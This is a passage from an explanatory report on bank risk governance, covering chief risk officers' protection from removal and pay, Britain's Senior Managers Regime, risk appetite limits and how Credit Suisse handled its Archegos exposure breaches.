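The OCC acknowledged that exempt banks might devote fewer resources to risk management, but it considered this risk low because they would remain under supervision and would still have to operate safely. That seems somewhat inconsistent with a forecast that assumes a 10% cut in staff. Some of the duplication may well be wasteful, but independent checking deliberately duplicates work, since a second person has to look at a risk that the business has already assessed.

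The agency also pointed to other governance rules, including Regulation YY. Exempt banks' holding companies would still need a CRO and a board risk committee if they had at least $50 billion in assets. But the exemption would remove the OCC's requirements that a bank's chief risk executive have unrestricted access to the board and report disagreements with the chief executive. It would also remove the OCC's procedures for limit breaches. Regulation YY is much less specific on these points.

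A bank's size is also an imperfect guide to its risk. Washington Mutual, a federal savings bank, had about $307 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Even adjusted for inflation, that would be well below the new threshold.

In the notice, the OCC also asked whether it should go further and rescind the guidelines altogether, turn them into non-binding guidance, or drop the standard on challenging management. It asked, too, whether boards should be able to rely on risk assessments from front line units as well as from independent risk management and internal audit. In the example, that change would let the directors cite the property unit's own view that the office loan was safe.

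The comment period closed on 2 March 2026, and the OCC does not appear to have adopted the change by early December. Appendix D still contained the $50 billion threshold in late August. Its only recent amendment, in April, removed reputation risk from the list of risks a framework should cover, as part of a rule that stops regulators from using that category. The OCC (2026) also rescinded related guidelines on recovery planning that month, but none of the final rules it had published by 1 September changed which banks must follow the heightened standards. In a speech on 18 November, the head of the agency, Jonathan Gould, promised to "double down" on reforming supervision. Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026) reported that he named capital requirements, money-laundering rules and community lending as his priorities for new rules.

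The 38 banks must still follow the standards, but examiners have less scope to press them over weak procedures. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule that, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026), sets a higher threshold for supervisory findings and focuses them on financial harm. If a bank fails to record how it resolved a breach, but the loan is still being repaid, an examiner may now struggle to justify a formal demand that it improve.

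## Protection from removal and control over pay

Under the OCC's standards, a chief risk executive should tell the directors when he or she thinks the chief executive is wrong. The two still have to work together afterward, and a CRO who expects to lose the job or a bonus for speaking up may decide that the disagreement isn't significant enough to report. Regulators have therefore written rules on who may appoint, pay and dismiss the CRO.

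The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) contains the fullest set of rules on chief risk officers' removal and pay, and the Committee restated them in its *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). In the European Union, article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a 2013 law on bank supervision, restricts the dismissal of chief risk officers. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) amended that article. American banks are subject to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's heightened standards and the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY. British banks follow the *Risk Control* part of the Prudential Regulation Authority's Rulebook and guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority.

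| | Appointment | Pay | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves pay and budget | Board or risk committee approves. The bank announces the removal and discusses the reasons with its supervisor |
| EU directive, as amended | At large banks, the supervisor assesses the officer and can block a candidate | Remuneration committee oversees it directly | Not "without prior approval of the management body in its supervisory function" |
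| US heightened standards | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves each year | Board or risk committee approves |
| Regulation YY | Company must appoint a CRO, but the rule does not say who chooses | Must be "consistent with providing an objective assessment of the risks" | Nothing |
| British rules | Regulators approve the individual | Board or a sub-committee approves (FCA guidance) | Not "without prior approval of the management body" |

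### Who has to agree to a dismissal

Of the five texts, only the Basel principles recommend that a bank announce publicly when it removes its CRO. They also recommend that the bank discuss its reasons with the supervisor.

The EU's "management body in its supervisory function" means the directors when they are overseeing the executives. In a country with two-tier boards, such as Germany, it means the supervisory board, on which no executive sits. Because the directors' approval must be "prior", a chief executive cannot dismiss the CRO first and ask them to ratify the decision afterward.

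Title VII of the original directive, *Prudential Supervision*, gave this protection to the head of risk management. The amendment, as published by the Council of the EU, extends it to the heads of compliance and internal audit. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the amendment into national law.

A new article 91a also requires supervisors to assess whether the people in these posts at large banks have the reputation, knowledge and experience they need. Supervisors can block a candidate or remove someone already in the post. This does little to protect a good officer whom the chief executive wants to dismiss, but it makes it harder to appoint an unqualified successor. Supervisors still have to use such powers, and the FSA did not do so with Jo Dawson at HBOS.

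The PRA's rule implements the same article of the directive but leaves out the words "in its supervisory function", although the neighbouring rule on the risk function's reports to the board includes them. So a British chief executive with a seat on the board can apparently vote on the CRO's dismissal. One vote will rarely change the result where most directors are independent, but the other directors may speak less freely with the chief executive in the room.

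In the United States, the OCC requires the board or its risk committee to approve "all decisions regarding the appointment or removal" of a chief risk executive, but it does not require the bank to announce a removal. Securities law requires a listed company to announce the departure of its chief executive or chief financial officer within four business days, but generally requires this for a CRO only if the CRO is among the company's highest-paid executives.

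The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY does not mention removing the CRO. Section 252.33 covers only the CRO's appointment, duties, pay and reporting lines. Federal regulations use the same wording on pay and reporting for large savings and loan holding companies.

The chief executive of an $80 billion holding company could therefore dismiss its CRO without breaking Regulation YY. Doing so without telling the risk committee would be awkward, since the CRO reports directly to it. The company's own rules may also require a vote. If the CRO is also chief risk executive of the group's national bank, the OCC's standards protect the job at the bank.

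However, the OCC's standards do not cover state-chartered banks, and the proposal would exempt most of the national banks they now cover. Boards at those banks could still require their own approval for a dismissal, but the OCC would no longer ask them to.

### What a dismissal costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that a CRO earns $1.5 million a year and expects a dismissal to cost two years' pay, because there are few jobs at that level and other banks will ask what went wrong. Opposing a deal the chief executive favours brings the CRO no personal gain. If the chief executive can dismiss people quietly and does so after three in ten such objections, an objection costs the CRO $900,000 on average. If a rule requiring board approval for dismissals reduces that to one in ten, the average cost falls to $300,000. Protection from removal reduces the expected loss from objecting, but the CRO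 is still better off financially by staying quiet.

Dismissal becomes less likely because the chief executive must first give the directors a reason, and they can ask the CRO for another account. If the CRO has just reported a disagreement over office loans, the directors will probably notice the timing. A supervisor who hears the reasons can send examiners to look at the loans. A chief executive who is confident about the loans may not mind this scrutiny, but one with something to hide has much more to lose, so the rule should be most effective at deterring the most harmful dismissals.

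Protection from removal can also protect bad officers. A bank has to be able to replace a CRO who misjudges risks or falls out with everyone. None of the five texts gives the CRO a fixed term or lets a supervisor veto a dismissal. This seems a sensible compromise, since a CRO whom neither the executives nor the directors trust is unlikely to influence anyone.

### Pay that depends on the risk-takers' profits

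At HBOS, the pay of risk staff inside each division depended on the division's performance. The hypothetical $500 million loan to an office developer, which a bank's chief risk executive opposes, shows the problem with this arrangement. At a 2% margin, the loan would bring in $10 million a year. If the executive's bonus were 0.5% of the property unit's profit, stopping the loan would reduce that bonus by $50,000 a year. If the executive let the loan through and the developer defaulted in the fourth year, the executive would already have collected $150,000 and would keep it unless the bank could reclaim bonuses.

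The OCC and the Basel Committee deal with this mainly by requiring the board or its risk committee to approve the officer's pay. That helps if the directors examine how the bonus works, but they could still approve the formula in the example. The Federal Reserve instead sets a test for the pay itself. A bonus based on the property unit's profit would almost certainly fail that test, but Regulation YY does not assign anyone to check before the company pays it.

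Article 92 of the EU directive requires banks to pay control staff for achieving the goals of their own function, regardless of how the businesses they check perform. It also requires the board's remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of the head of risk. Under the amended directive, as the Council of the EU published it, supervisors must be able to fine a bank up to 10% of its annual net turnover for breaking the pay rules.

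A CRO's bonus can create bad incentives even when it isn't linked to any one business. If it is paid in the bank's shares, or from a pool that grows with the whole group's profit, the CRO gains when the bank takes more risk with little capital. Rewarding the CRO for few limit breaches would encourage loose limits, and rewarding low losses would encourage the CRO to refuse good loans. A higher salary and a smaller bonus avoid most of these problems but leave the bank less able to reward good work.

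Whoever appraises the CRO has some power over the CRO's pay, even if someone else approves it. The FCA expects a British bank's CRO to report day to day to the chief executive, the chief finance officer or another executive director. If that executive describes the CRO as obstructive, directors who see the CRO only a few times a year may have little evidence of their own to judge whether that is fair.

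### Ways round the rules

A negotiated resignation is probably the easiest way around these protections. The EU and British rules apply when a bank removes the CRO. A CRO who resigns in return for a year's pay and a good reference has, on paper, chosen to leave. The directors may have to approve the payment, but they don't vote on a dismissal. The Basel Committee also asks boards to approve "other changes to the CRO position", a requirement that is harder to avoid, but it calls for a public announcement only when a CRO is removed. Supervisors could close some of this gap by interviewing every departing CRO alone.

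Resignations of this kind also make turnover figures hard to interpret. The rapid turnover of Group Risk Directors at HBOS looks like a warning in hindsight, but CROs also leave for promotions and better offers. A CRO who stays for ten years may be well protected, or may never have objected to anything important. Researchers would need to know which departures followed a dispute with the chief executive, and confidentiality clauses in severance agreements can keep those disputes secret.

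A chief executive can also remove a CRO by moving them to another job. In 2007, Lehman Brothers moved its CRO, Madelyn Antoncic, to a post in government relations and replaced her with Christopher O'Meara, its outgoing chief financial officer. An EU bank would now need its directors' prior approval for such a move, because the officer would no longer be head of risk, even though the bank had not dismissed her.

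Other reorganisations reduce the CRO's responsibilities without changing the title. The OCC allows a bank to have several chief risk executives, so a chief executive who dislikes one officer's view of property lending could give responsibility for credit risk to a new one. The directors would have to approve the appointment, which at least gives them a chance to ask why the bank needs another risk executive. Another part of the 2024 amendment requires EU banks to keep an up-to-date map of duties and reporting lines and show it to supervisors on request. Supervisors can compare versions to see whether the CRO has lost responsibilities.

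Most of these protections cover only the head of the risk function. JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its chief investment office in London. The bank had a CRO and a board risk committee, and the investment office had its own CRO, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the Senate Banking Committee that the London operation had misinformed senior management. Bank Director concluded from JPMorgan's experience that these controls do not reduce risk. One loss is limited evidence for that conclusion, but it does point to a gap in the protections. A risk officer inside a business unit may be the first to see a loss building, and the unit's managers may have far more say over that officer's career than the board does.

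A chief executive who can't easily remove the CRO can underfund the risk department instead. If the risk budget stays at $100 million while the bank grows by 10% a year, after three years the bank will be a third larger and will spend a quarter less on risk management per dollar of assets, without anyone having proposed a cut. To prevent this, the Basel principles call for the board or risk committee to approve the CRO's budget, and the EU and British rules require the risk function to have sufficient resources. The OCC asks independent risk management to maintain the staffing levels it needs, which makes the chief risk executive responsible for a shortage that someone else may have caused. A slow search for a new CRO can also weaken the function. Regulation YY sets no deadline for filling a vacancy, which mattered at Silicon Valley Bank in 2022.

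All these rules depend on directors being willing to protect the officer, and HBOS's directors probably would not have protected Paul Moore. A rule about the CRO might not have covered him, because he ran only regulatory risk. Even if it had, the non-executive directors who strongly criticised him would very likely have approved his removal. A duty to discuss the reasons for removing him with the supervisor would not have added much either, because the FSA already knew of his complaint.

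A public announcement might have made more difference, because shareholders would have learned of the dispute about four years earlier, while there was still time to change course. However, Moore's complaints were about the Retail division, so they would have drawn shareholders' attention away from the worst losses.

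## Britain's route from the Walker Review to personal accountability

In February 2009, the month Paul Moore's complaints about HBOS became public, the British prime minister asked David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review the governance of the country's banks. Walker received more than 180 written comments on a draft and published the final version, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009), that November.

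### Walker's diagnosis and his recommendations

Walker observed that banks in the same country, with the same markets and regulators, had fared very differently. He argued that only differences in how people ran them could fully explain this. Luck probably played a larger part than he allowed, but boards had mostly chosen the lines of business that determined whether their banks survived.

Walker thought the main failings of bank boards related "much more to patterns of behaviour than to organisation". He believed that executives should present a proposal for each major decision, the board should challenge it and then decide, and the executives should have full power to carry out the decision. Many boards seemed to have skipped the challenge. He therefore wanted directors who knew more about finance and had more time. Several non-executive directors of a major bank should each expect to give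 it 30 to 36 days a year, and the chairman about two-thirds of his or her working time.

He also recommended that banks in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, set up a board risk committee, separate from the audit committee, to advise the board on the bank's current exposures and how much risk to take in future. Before a large acquisition, the committee would make sure that someone had examined the risks, with outside advice where possible. Royal Bank of Scotland, which the government had to rescue in 2008, had led the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007 after very limited checks.

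Walker wanted the CRO to work across the whole enterprise with "total independence from individual business units". The CRO would report to the risk committee as well as to the chief executive or finance chief, and could go straight to the committee's chair if necessary. Walker also wanted the board to control the CRO's removal, as British rules now require.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) carried this out mainly through guidance. Its January 2010 consultation paper, *Effective corporate governance*, set out the FSA's part in the work, and the final policy followed in September. Insurance Times' *Regulator outlines latest steps to address corporate governance at firms* reported that the FSA "strongly encouraged" listed banks and insurers to have risk committees and CROs where appropriate. The guidance in the PRA Rulebook made the CRO accountable primarily to the board and called for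 groups to place the CRO high enough to take account of risks across all their companies. Britain made risk committees compulsory for significant banks only in 2014, to comply with the EU's Capital Requirements Directive.

Walker preferred light regulation because he expected over-specific rules to produce box-ticking and doubted that regulators could order directors to behave differently. But he proposed a committee, a post and a reporting line, which are all changes to organisation and so somewhat at odds with his diagnosis that the problem was behaviour. The law firm Mayer Brown also warned that directors might come to see risk as a specialist subject and stop monitoring it themselves.

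### Why Parliament wanted named individuals

Parliament set up its Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after regulators fined Barclays for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The Commission published its final report in June 2013. UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* lists personal responsibility for senior bankers first among the areas of reform. Pioneers Post's *Sanctions and whistle-blower safety to change banking culture* (2013) quotes the Commission's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, as calling personal accountability "little more than an illusion in many parts of banking".

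Regulators already approved senior bankers in advance under the Approved Persons Regime, but they often could not establish afterwards who had been responsible for what. A committee had approved the loan, a deputy had run the limits system, and the executive in charge had not seen the report. In its response to the Commission, the FCA wrote that individuals had "claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decision-making". Mondaq's *Personal responsibility of directors and senior managers of banks* reported the Commission's view that regulators had put cases against senior people in the "too difficult" box. After HBOS collapsed, the FSA fined one executive, Peter Cummings, who had run the Corporate division.

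New committees and reporting lines can make this worse, because each gives executives another group to share a decision with. The Commission also criticised the three lines of defence, because it thought that banks had blurred them and that revenue earners had dominated the people meant to check them. But most of the misconduct it examined happened before banks had adopted Walker's recommendations, so its findings are not a fair test of those recommendations.

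The Commission recommended assigning each important responsibility to one senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work. It wrote that "Responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned", and the Bank of England adopted this as the principle of the new system in its *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*. Parliament passed the necessary law in December 2013, and the Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016.

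### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The regulators number each senior management function (SMF) at a bank, and the chief risk function is SMF4. Its holder has overall responsibility for the bank's risk controls, including how the bank sets and manages its exposures, and reports on them directly to the board.

Before a bank appoints a chief risk officer, it must check that the candidate is fit for the job and then apply to the PRA, which needs the FCA's consent to approve anyone. The regulators can interview the candidate, refuse the application or attach conditions.

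The bank submits a statement of responsibilities with the application, describing what the candidate will answer for. The bank also keeps a map of how all its senior managers' responsibilities fit together. If the CRO's statement covers credit risk but nobody's covers the risk of fraud, the gap should show up on the map before anything goes wrong.

The PRA also requires every large bank to assign each responsibility on a set list to a named senior manager. One is to safeguard the independence of the risk function and oversee its performance. This normally goes to the non-executive director who chairs the board risk committee, since CROs can hardly safeguard their own independence. That director therefore has a personal reason to protect the CRO. If the chief executive understaffs the risk department, the regulators can ask the chair what he or she did about it.

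Senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent their bank from breaking regulatory requirements in their areas of responsibility. Parliament first wrote this duty as a presumption of guilt, so when a bank broke a rule, the responsible manager would have had to prove that he or she had taken reasonable steps. The Building Societies Association's *Strengthening accountability in banking* called this reversal of the burden of proof "contrary to fair justice". Mondaq's *Individual accountability the senior managers and beyond* reported others' fears that good candidates would refuse senior jobs or demand more pay for the risk. The government gave way in October 2015, before the regime had started, and put the burden of proof on the regulators. The regulators can fine managers who fail in this duty or ban them from the industry.

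### A limit breached for six months

Suppose a British bank limits its loans to office developers to £4 billion, but the total stands at £4.5 billion from January to the end of June. Exceeding an internal limit isn't an offence, so the regulators would first have to show that the bank itself had broken a requirement, most likely the PRA's rule that a bank must have effective risk-management systems. That would be hard to show if the bank had spotted the excess within a week and was reducing it, but much easier if nobody had made a decision about it for six months.

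The regulators would then look at individuals. RPC's *Enforcing the duty of responsibility against senior managers* describes two lists of considerations they proposed, one for deciding whether a manager was responsible for the activity and the other for deciding whether the manager took reasonable steps. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) predicted that managers with clear statements of responsibilities would find it difficult to deny responsibility, so cases would depend on what they had done.

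| Senior manager | Answers for | Conduct that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Head of commercial banking | Keeping lending within the limit | Kept approving office loans after January |
| CRO | Monitoring the limit and escalating the breach | Saw the monthly figures but never took them to the risk committee |
| Chair of the risk committee | The risk function's independence and performance | Ignored the CRO's request for a private meeting |
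| Chief executive | Running the bank | Told the CRO to leave the breach out of the board's papers |

The CRO's position depends on what happened early in the year. Suppose that in January she told the head of commercial banking in writing to stop making new office loans, and informed the chief executive. In February she asked the risk committee to raise the limit or approve a plan to get back under it by September, and the committee chose the plan. The bank would still be over its limit in June, but she would have a good defence even if a large developer defaulted in July, because the regulators are supposed to judge a manager by what was reasonable at the time.

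A weaker CRO marks the figure in red in six monthly reports, sends the lending team two reminders, and later points out that the committee never asked about it. He has plenty of documents, but they mostly show that he knew about the breach and left it to other people. The regulators now have to prove that he did too little, whereas the abandoned presumption would have required him to prove that he did enough. In this case, that looks fairly easy for the regulators to prove.

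The regulators can hold several people accountable for the same failure, including both the lender who caused the breach and the CRO who let it continue.

### Few cases and favourable surveys

The regulators have punished few senior bankers under the regime. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case had little to do with how he supervised part of the bank. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 for failing to ensure that a supplier was ready for a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

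The next case involved a CRO's work more directly. In 2025 the PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, who at various times had also done some or all of the work of its CRO and chief financial officer. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* counted this as only the second action on "reasonable steps" under the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, which the regulators enforce alongside the duty. The PRA set out separately what it had expected of Hunter in each of his three jobs, which the law firm took as a sign that responsibility for weak systems and controls will seldom rest with one person.

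Two such cases in nine years could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators still find these cases difficult. The Commission wanted to make enforcement against individuals easier, and the record on that narrow point is disappointing.

The PRA's own evaluation, published in December 2020, was much more favourable. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The law firm DAC Beachcroft wrote that the regime had been widely hailed as a success and that regulators abroad had copied it. But banks have a reason to please their supervisor, and this kind of survey can't show whether they took less risk.

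### Does liability strengthen the risk officer's hand?

When a chief executive wants a problem kept quiet, a CRO with a statement of responsibilities has good grounds to refuse, because the CRO is personally accountable for it. If the CRO objects in writing and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the chief executive will also find it harder to claim ignorance later. This second effect probably matters more, since it works even when the CRO has little other authority.

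The size of the penalties also matters. Suppose the hypothetical CRO from earlier earns £1.5 million a year and loses £300,000 on average by objecting to a deal, even with the board's protection. A fine like Abarca's would not outweigh that loss, even if it were certain to follow from silence. But if a ban from the industry cost the CRO ten years' pay, or £15 million, a 2% chance of a ban would be enough to make the expected loss from silence equal to the loss from objecting. The regime therefore deters well-paid officers almost entirely through the threat to their careers.

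The case against liability starts from the same written objection. If a memo protects its author, everyone has a reason to write one. A CRO may send the risk committee forty warnings a quarter so that no one can later say a problem went unreported, and the directors may then miss the two that matter. CROs may also refuse sound loans, because regulators won't fine them for profits the bank didn't make.

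The FCA estimates that its latest proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). That implies firms spend roughly £434 million a year in total. But this total covers most of the financial industry, and much of the work concerns certification, in which firms themselves vouch for the fitness of less senior staff. It therefore provides little evidence on whether CROs in particular have become more defensive.

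Liability probably helps a CRO who already wants to object, because it gives them a reason that colleagues can accept. It does less for one who mainly wants to stay out of trouble, since that person may think it safest just to document everything. The six-month example suggests that regulators could partly remedy this by giving CROs credit for getting a decision from the committee and very little for circulating a report.

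### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and both regulators consulted on a lighter regime in July 2025. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) describes a widespread desire to streamline the regime without undermining its benefits. The regulators made the first changes in April 2026. Most took effect on 24 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026).

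One of these changes affects a bank whose CRO leaves suddenly. Previously, an unapproved stand-in could do a senior manager's job for up to 12 weeks, and the bank had to have an approved replacement by the end of that period. The bank now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can stay until the regulators decide. Because the regulators have three months to decide, an unapproved stand-in could run a risk department for nearly six months. *SM&CR reform* (Pithia, Manchanda and Velkova, 2026) explains that another senior manager must take over the formal responsibilities in the meantime, so somebody is still accountable for them.

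The UK government also plans to cut the regulators' deadline for approvals from three months to two (*Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). This would change little in practice. The FCA (2026) reported that it already decided 94.7% of applications within two months, and that the PRA decided 98%.

The proposals of 22 October 2026 go further. The regulators would abolish formal certification for about 139,000 people, although firms would still have to check that these employees were competent. For some senior management functions, banks would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of asking for approval first. These managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps. According to EconoTimes, the FCA acknowledged that regulators could end up with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could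 Open Door To Bad Apples* gave a similar warning. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to bring in the changes in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

Cutting certification should remove a good deal of paperwork without weakening the CRO. Prior approval is more valuable, at least for the chief risk function, because a fine comes years after a bank has appointed the wrong person, when the loans are already on its books. The FSA could have refused Jo Dawson before she took over Group Risk at HBOS, but if the bank had only had to notify it of the appointment, the FSA would have had to find grounds for removing her afterwards.

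## Risk appetite statements and limits as the officer's working tool

A CRO who objects to a deal is in a much stronger position if the directors have already put in writing how much risk they will accept. Otherwise, a cautious executive is disagreeing with an optimistic one, and at HBOS the optimists usually won. The American rules make risk officers responsible for limits but let each bank set the numbers.

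### From the board's statement to a lender's limit

Banks and supervisors used to mean different things by the same words, so the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) set out common definitions:

- **Risk capacity** is the most risk a bank can take with its current resources before it runs short of the capital, cash, staff or systems it needs, or fails in its obligations to depositors and others.
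- **Risk appetite** is the total amount and the types of risk the bank is willing to take, within its capacity, to achieve its objectives.
- **Risk limits** are the numbers that divide this appetite among business lines, subsidiaries, types of risk and concentrations.
- **Risk profile** is the risk the bank actually has at a given moment.

A well-run bank keeps its profile within its appetite and its appetite some way below its capacity, which leaves room for mistakes.

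The hypothetical national bank with $80 billion in assets has $7 billion of tier 1 capital. It needs $5 billion of that to satisfy its regulators, so its capacity for losses is $2 billion. The chief executive, the CRO and the chief financial officer propose that the bank should lose no more than $1.2 billion in a severe recession, and the directors agree. That figure goes into the risk appetite statement with others for cash and earnings, as well as written commitments on risks that are hard to measure, such as misconduct.

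The executives then divide up the $1.2 billion. They allow office lending to lose $600 million, all other lending $400 million and trading $100 million, and they hold back the last $100 million. The risk staff estimate that office loans would lose 15% of their value in such a recession, so the bank can hold $600 million ÷ 0.15 = $4 billion of them. The head of property lending might give each of her four regional teams a limit of $1 billion, which her lenders can follow without reading the board's statement.

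The CRO's staff also have to check that all the limits together are consistent with the board's appetite, a job that the World Economic Forum's *Why bank boards should set risk appetites* (2014) gives to the risk function. If the executives had set limits that allowed total losses of $1.6 billion, every unit could have obeyed its own limit while the bank exceeded its appetite by a third.

The 15% loss rate is an estimate. If the staff had chosen 20%, the same $600 million would support only $3 billion of office loans, and the bank, which has already lent $3.8 billion, would be $800 million over its limit. Whoever picks the loss rate therefore has a good deal of control over the limit.

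### Breaches, cures and waivers

A bank can breach a limit by adding to an exposure or because prices move. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the business unit should notice first and promptly tell the CRO and senior management. The CRO's staff monitor the same limits independently in case the unit doesn't report a breach. The CRO must promptly tell the chief executive and the board about any material breach that could push the bank beyond its risk appetite, and the chief executive should have a policy on when to tell the supervisor.

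The bank can then fix the breach by selling or hedging some of the exposure, or by taking more collateral. It can also waive the limit for a fixed period or raise it. The principles allow it to raise the limit if the bank as a whole stays within its appetite. In the example, the proposed $500 million office loan would take the total to $4.3 billion and the possible loss to $645 million. The executives could cover the extra $45 million from the $100 million they held back. The framework allows this because the bank would stay within the directors' $1.2 billion.

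Directors could not tell such an increase from Lehman's by looking at a list of open breaches, because raising a limit removes a breach from the list just as selling assets would. To judge whether the bank has become safer, they need to see how each breach was resolved as well as how many remain open.

### A breach that vanishes when the model changes

A bank can also eliminate a breach without changing the exposure or the limit. Economic value of equity is the value of a bank's assets minus its liabilities, and banks limit how far it may fall when interest rates move. The calculation uses duration, which is roughly the percentage by which an asset or liability loses value when rates rise by one percentage point.

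Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of 2, deposits of 90 with a duration of 1, and equity of 10. If rates rise by two percentage points, the assets lose 100 × 2 × 0.02 = 4.0. The deposits also fall in value, by 90 × 1 × 0.02 = 1.8, which offsets part of the loss because the bank still owes money at the old, lower rates. The net loss is 2.2, or 22% of equity, which exceeds the bank's limit of 15%.

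| | Deposit duration of 1 | Deposit duration of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on assets | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Saving on deposits | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Net loss | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Net loss as a share of equity | 22% | 4% |
| Against the 15% limit | Breach | No breach |

The banks in the two columns have the same loans, depositors and equity, and differ only in the assumption about deposits.

A bank has to estimate the duration of its deposits from customers' past behaviour. Most customers may withdraw their money whenever they like, but many leave it for years and accept a rate that lags behind the market. An analyst who argues for a duration of 2 instead of 1 may well be right. But when rates rise quickly, customers have more reason to move their money, and the cheap funding can disappear just when the bank is counting on it.

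This bank could get back to 15% by swapping longer assets for shorter ones until the average duration of its assets fell to 1.65, which would usually mean giving up income. It could also raise about 4.7 of new equity and hold it as cash, increasing its equity by nearly half. Both options are expensive. Lengthening the assumed life of deposits from 1 to 1.4 would also bring the figure back to 15%, and it costs nothing. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had changed its deposit assumptions after its model showed a breach.

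A bank can end a breach of a risk limit by changing the model that measures the risk, so control of the model matters as much as control of the limit. The Financial Stability Board makes the CRO responsible for the integrity of the bank's risk measurements, but a CRO under pressure may approve an assumption because it brings measured risk back under the limit. A sensible safeguard would be to treat any model change that ends a breach as a request for a higher limit. The directors would see the measured risk under both the old and new assumptions, and people who did not build the model would check the evidence for the new assumption.

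### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had limits, an independent risk department and several risk committees when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos Capital Management, in March 2021. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. A committee of the bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss, which conducted more than 80 interviews for its investigation. The findings appeared that July as Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

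Archegos bet on the shares of a few companies, mainly through swaps. Under a swap, the bank paid Archegos any gain on a share, and Archegos paid the bank any loss. The bank hedged itself, for example by buying the share. This was safe as long as Archegos could pay. If it could not, the bank would have to sell a large holding of falling shares, and its main protection would be the initial margin, a deposit Archegos put up at the start of each trade.

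In 2019 the bank agreed to cut this margin from an average of 20% to 7.5%. At the time, Archegos's swaps were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it held elsewhere at the bank. During 2020 they turned into bets on rising prices, but the margin stayed low. It was also fixed in dollars, so it protected the bank less as share prices rose. A deposit of $7.50 on $100 of shares is only 3.75% of the position once the shares have doubled. By September 2020 the average margin on Archegos's swaps was 5.9%.

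The bank's credit risk department, part of the second line, had set two limits for Archegos. One was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, an estimate of how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. The other was a $250 million limit on losses in a stress test, which normally assumed that shares in developed markets fell by 30%.

| Date | Potential exposure | Limit |
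|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | $203 million | $20 million |
| 24 August 2020 | $528 million | $20 million |
| End of December 2020 | $31 million | $20 million |
| 16 February 2021 | $529 million | $50 million |
| 5 March 2021 | $0.2 million | $50 million |
| 12 March 2021 | $227 million | $50 million |

For 169 days, the bank's records listed the breach of this limit as needing to be fixed. The stress test also showed a breach, with a possible loss of $604 million on 15 July 2020 and $828 million a week later. Archegos was then over the limit in virtually every week until it defaulted.

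Staff had some reason to doubt the potential exposure figures, because the bank had changed its model in January 2020 and some alarming results had turned out to be data errors. But the stress test pointed to the same danger. The model also understated the risk three weeks before the default, when it put potential exposure at about $220,000, partly because Archegos had posted another $500 million of margin in February.

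The stress test also had a serious weakness, because it assumed that all shares in a market fell together. The bank encouraged Archegos to add bets against whole stock indexes, which reduced the loss in the test. Those bets would pay out in a general crash but would do little if ViacomCBS and a few other large holdings fell while the rest of the market held up, which is roughly what happened.

Much of the bank's response made the breaches smaller only on paper. At the end of August 2020, the head of the business's own risk unit asked to judge Archegos by a milder test, in which developed markets fell by 20%. The credit risk department agreed and used that test until February. Even under that test, Archegos was at nearly twice the limit.

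The British subsidiary that held the swaps had its own ceiling of $400 million for a client with Archegos's credit rating. When the exposure reached $799 million, the credit risk department itself asked for a temporary ceiling of $900 million. It argued, among other things, that a sudden demand for margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". A senior risk officer approved the increase and later extended it. In December the bank moved the swaps to another subsidiary with a standard ceiling of $800 million, which Archegos immediately exceeded.

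Early in 2021 the credit risk department downgraded Archegos and raised both its potential exposure limit and its stress-test limit. The bank's guidelines capped potential exposure at $10 million for clients with the new, lower rating. The department recommended a limit of $50 million, which ended the breach because Archegos's potential exposure was about $46 million. The department also doubled the stress-test limit to $500 million without giving a separate reason.

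#### Who knew

In September 2020, the credit analyst who covered Archegos warned his supervisor that the risk unit inside the business had lost the people willing to push back on salespeople. A former sales executive who had dealt with Archegos for years was then running the unit.

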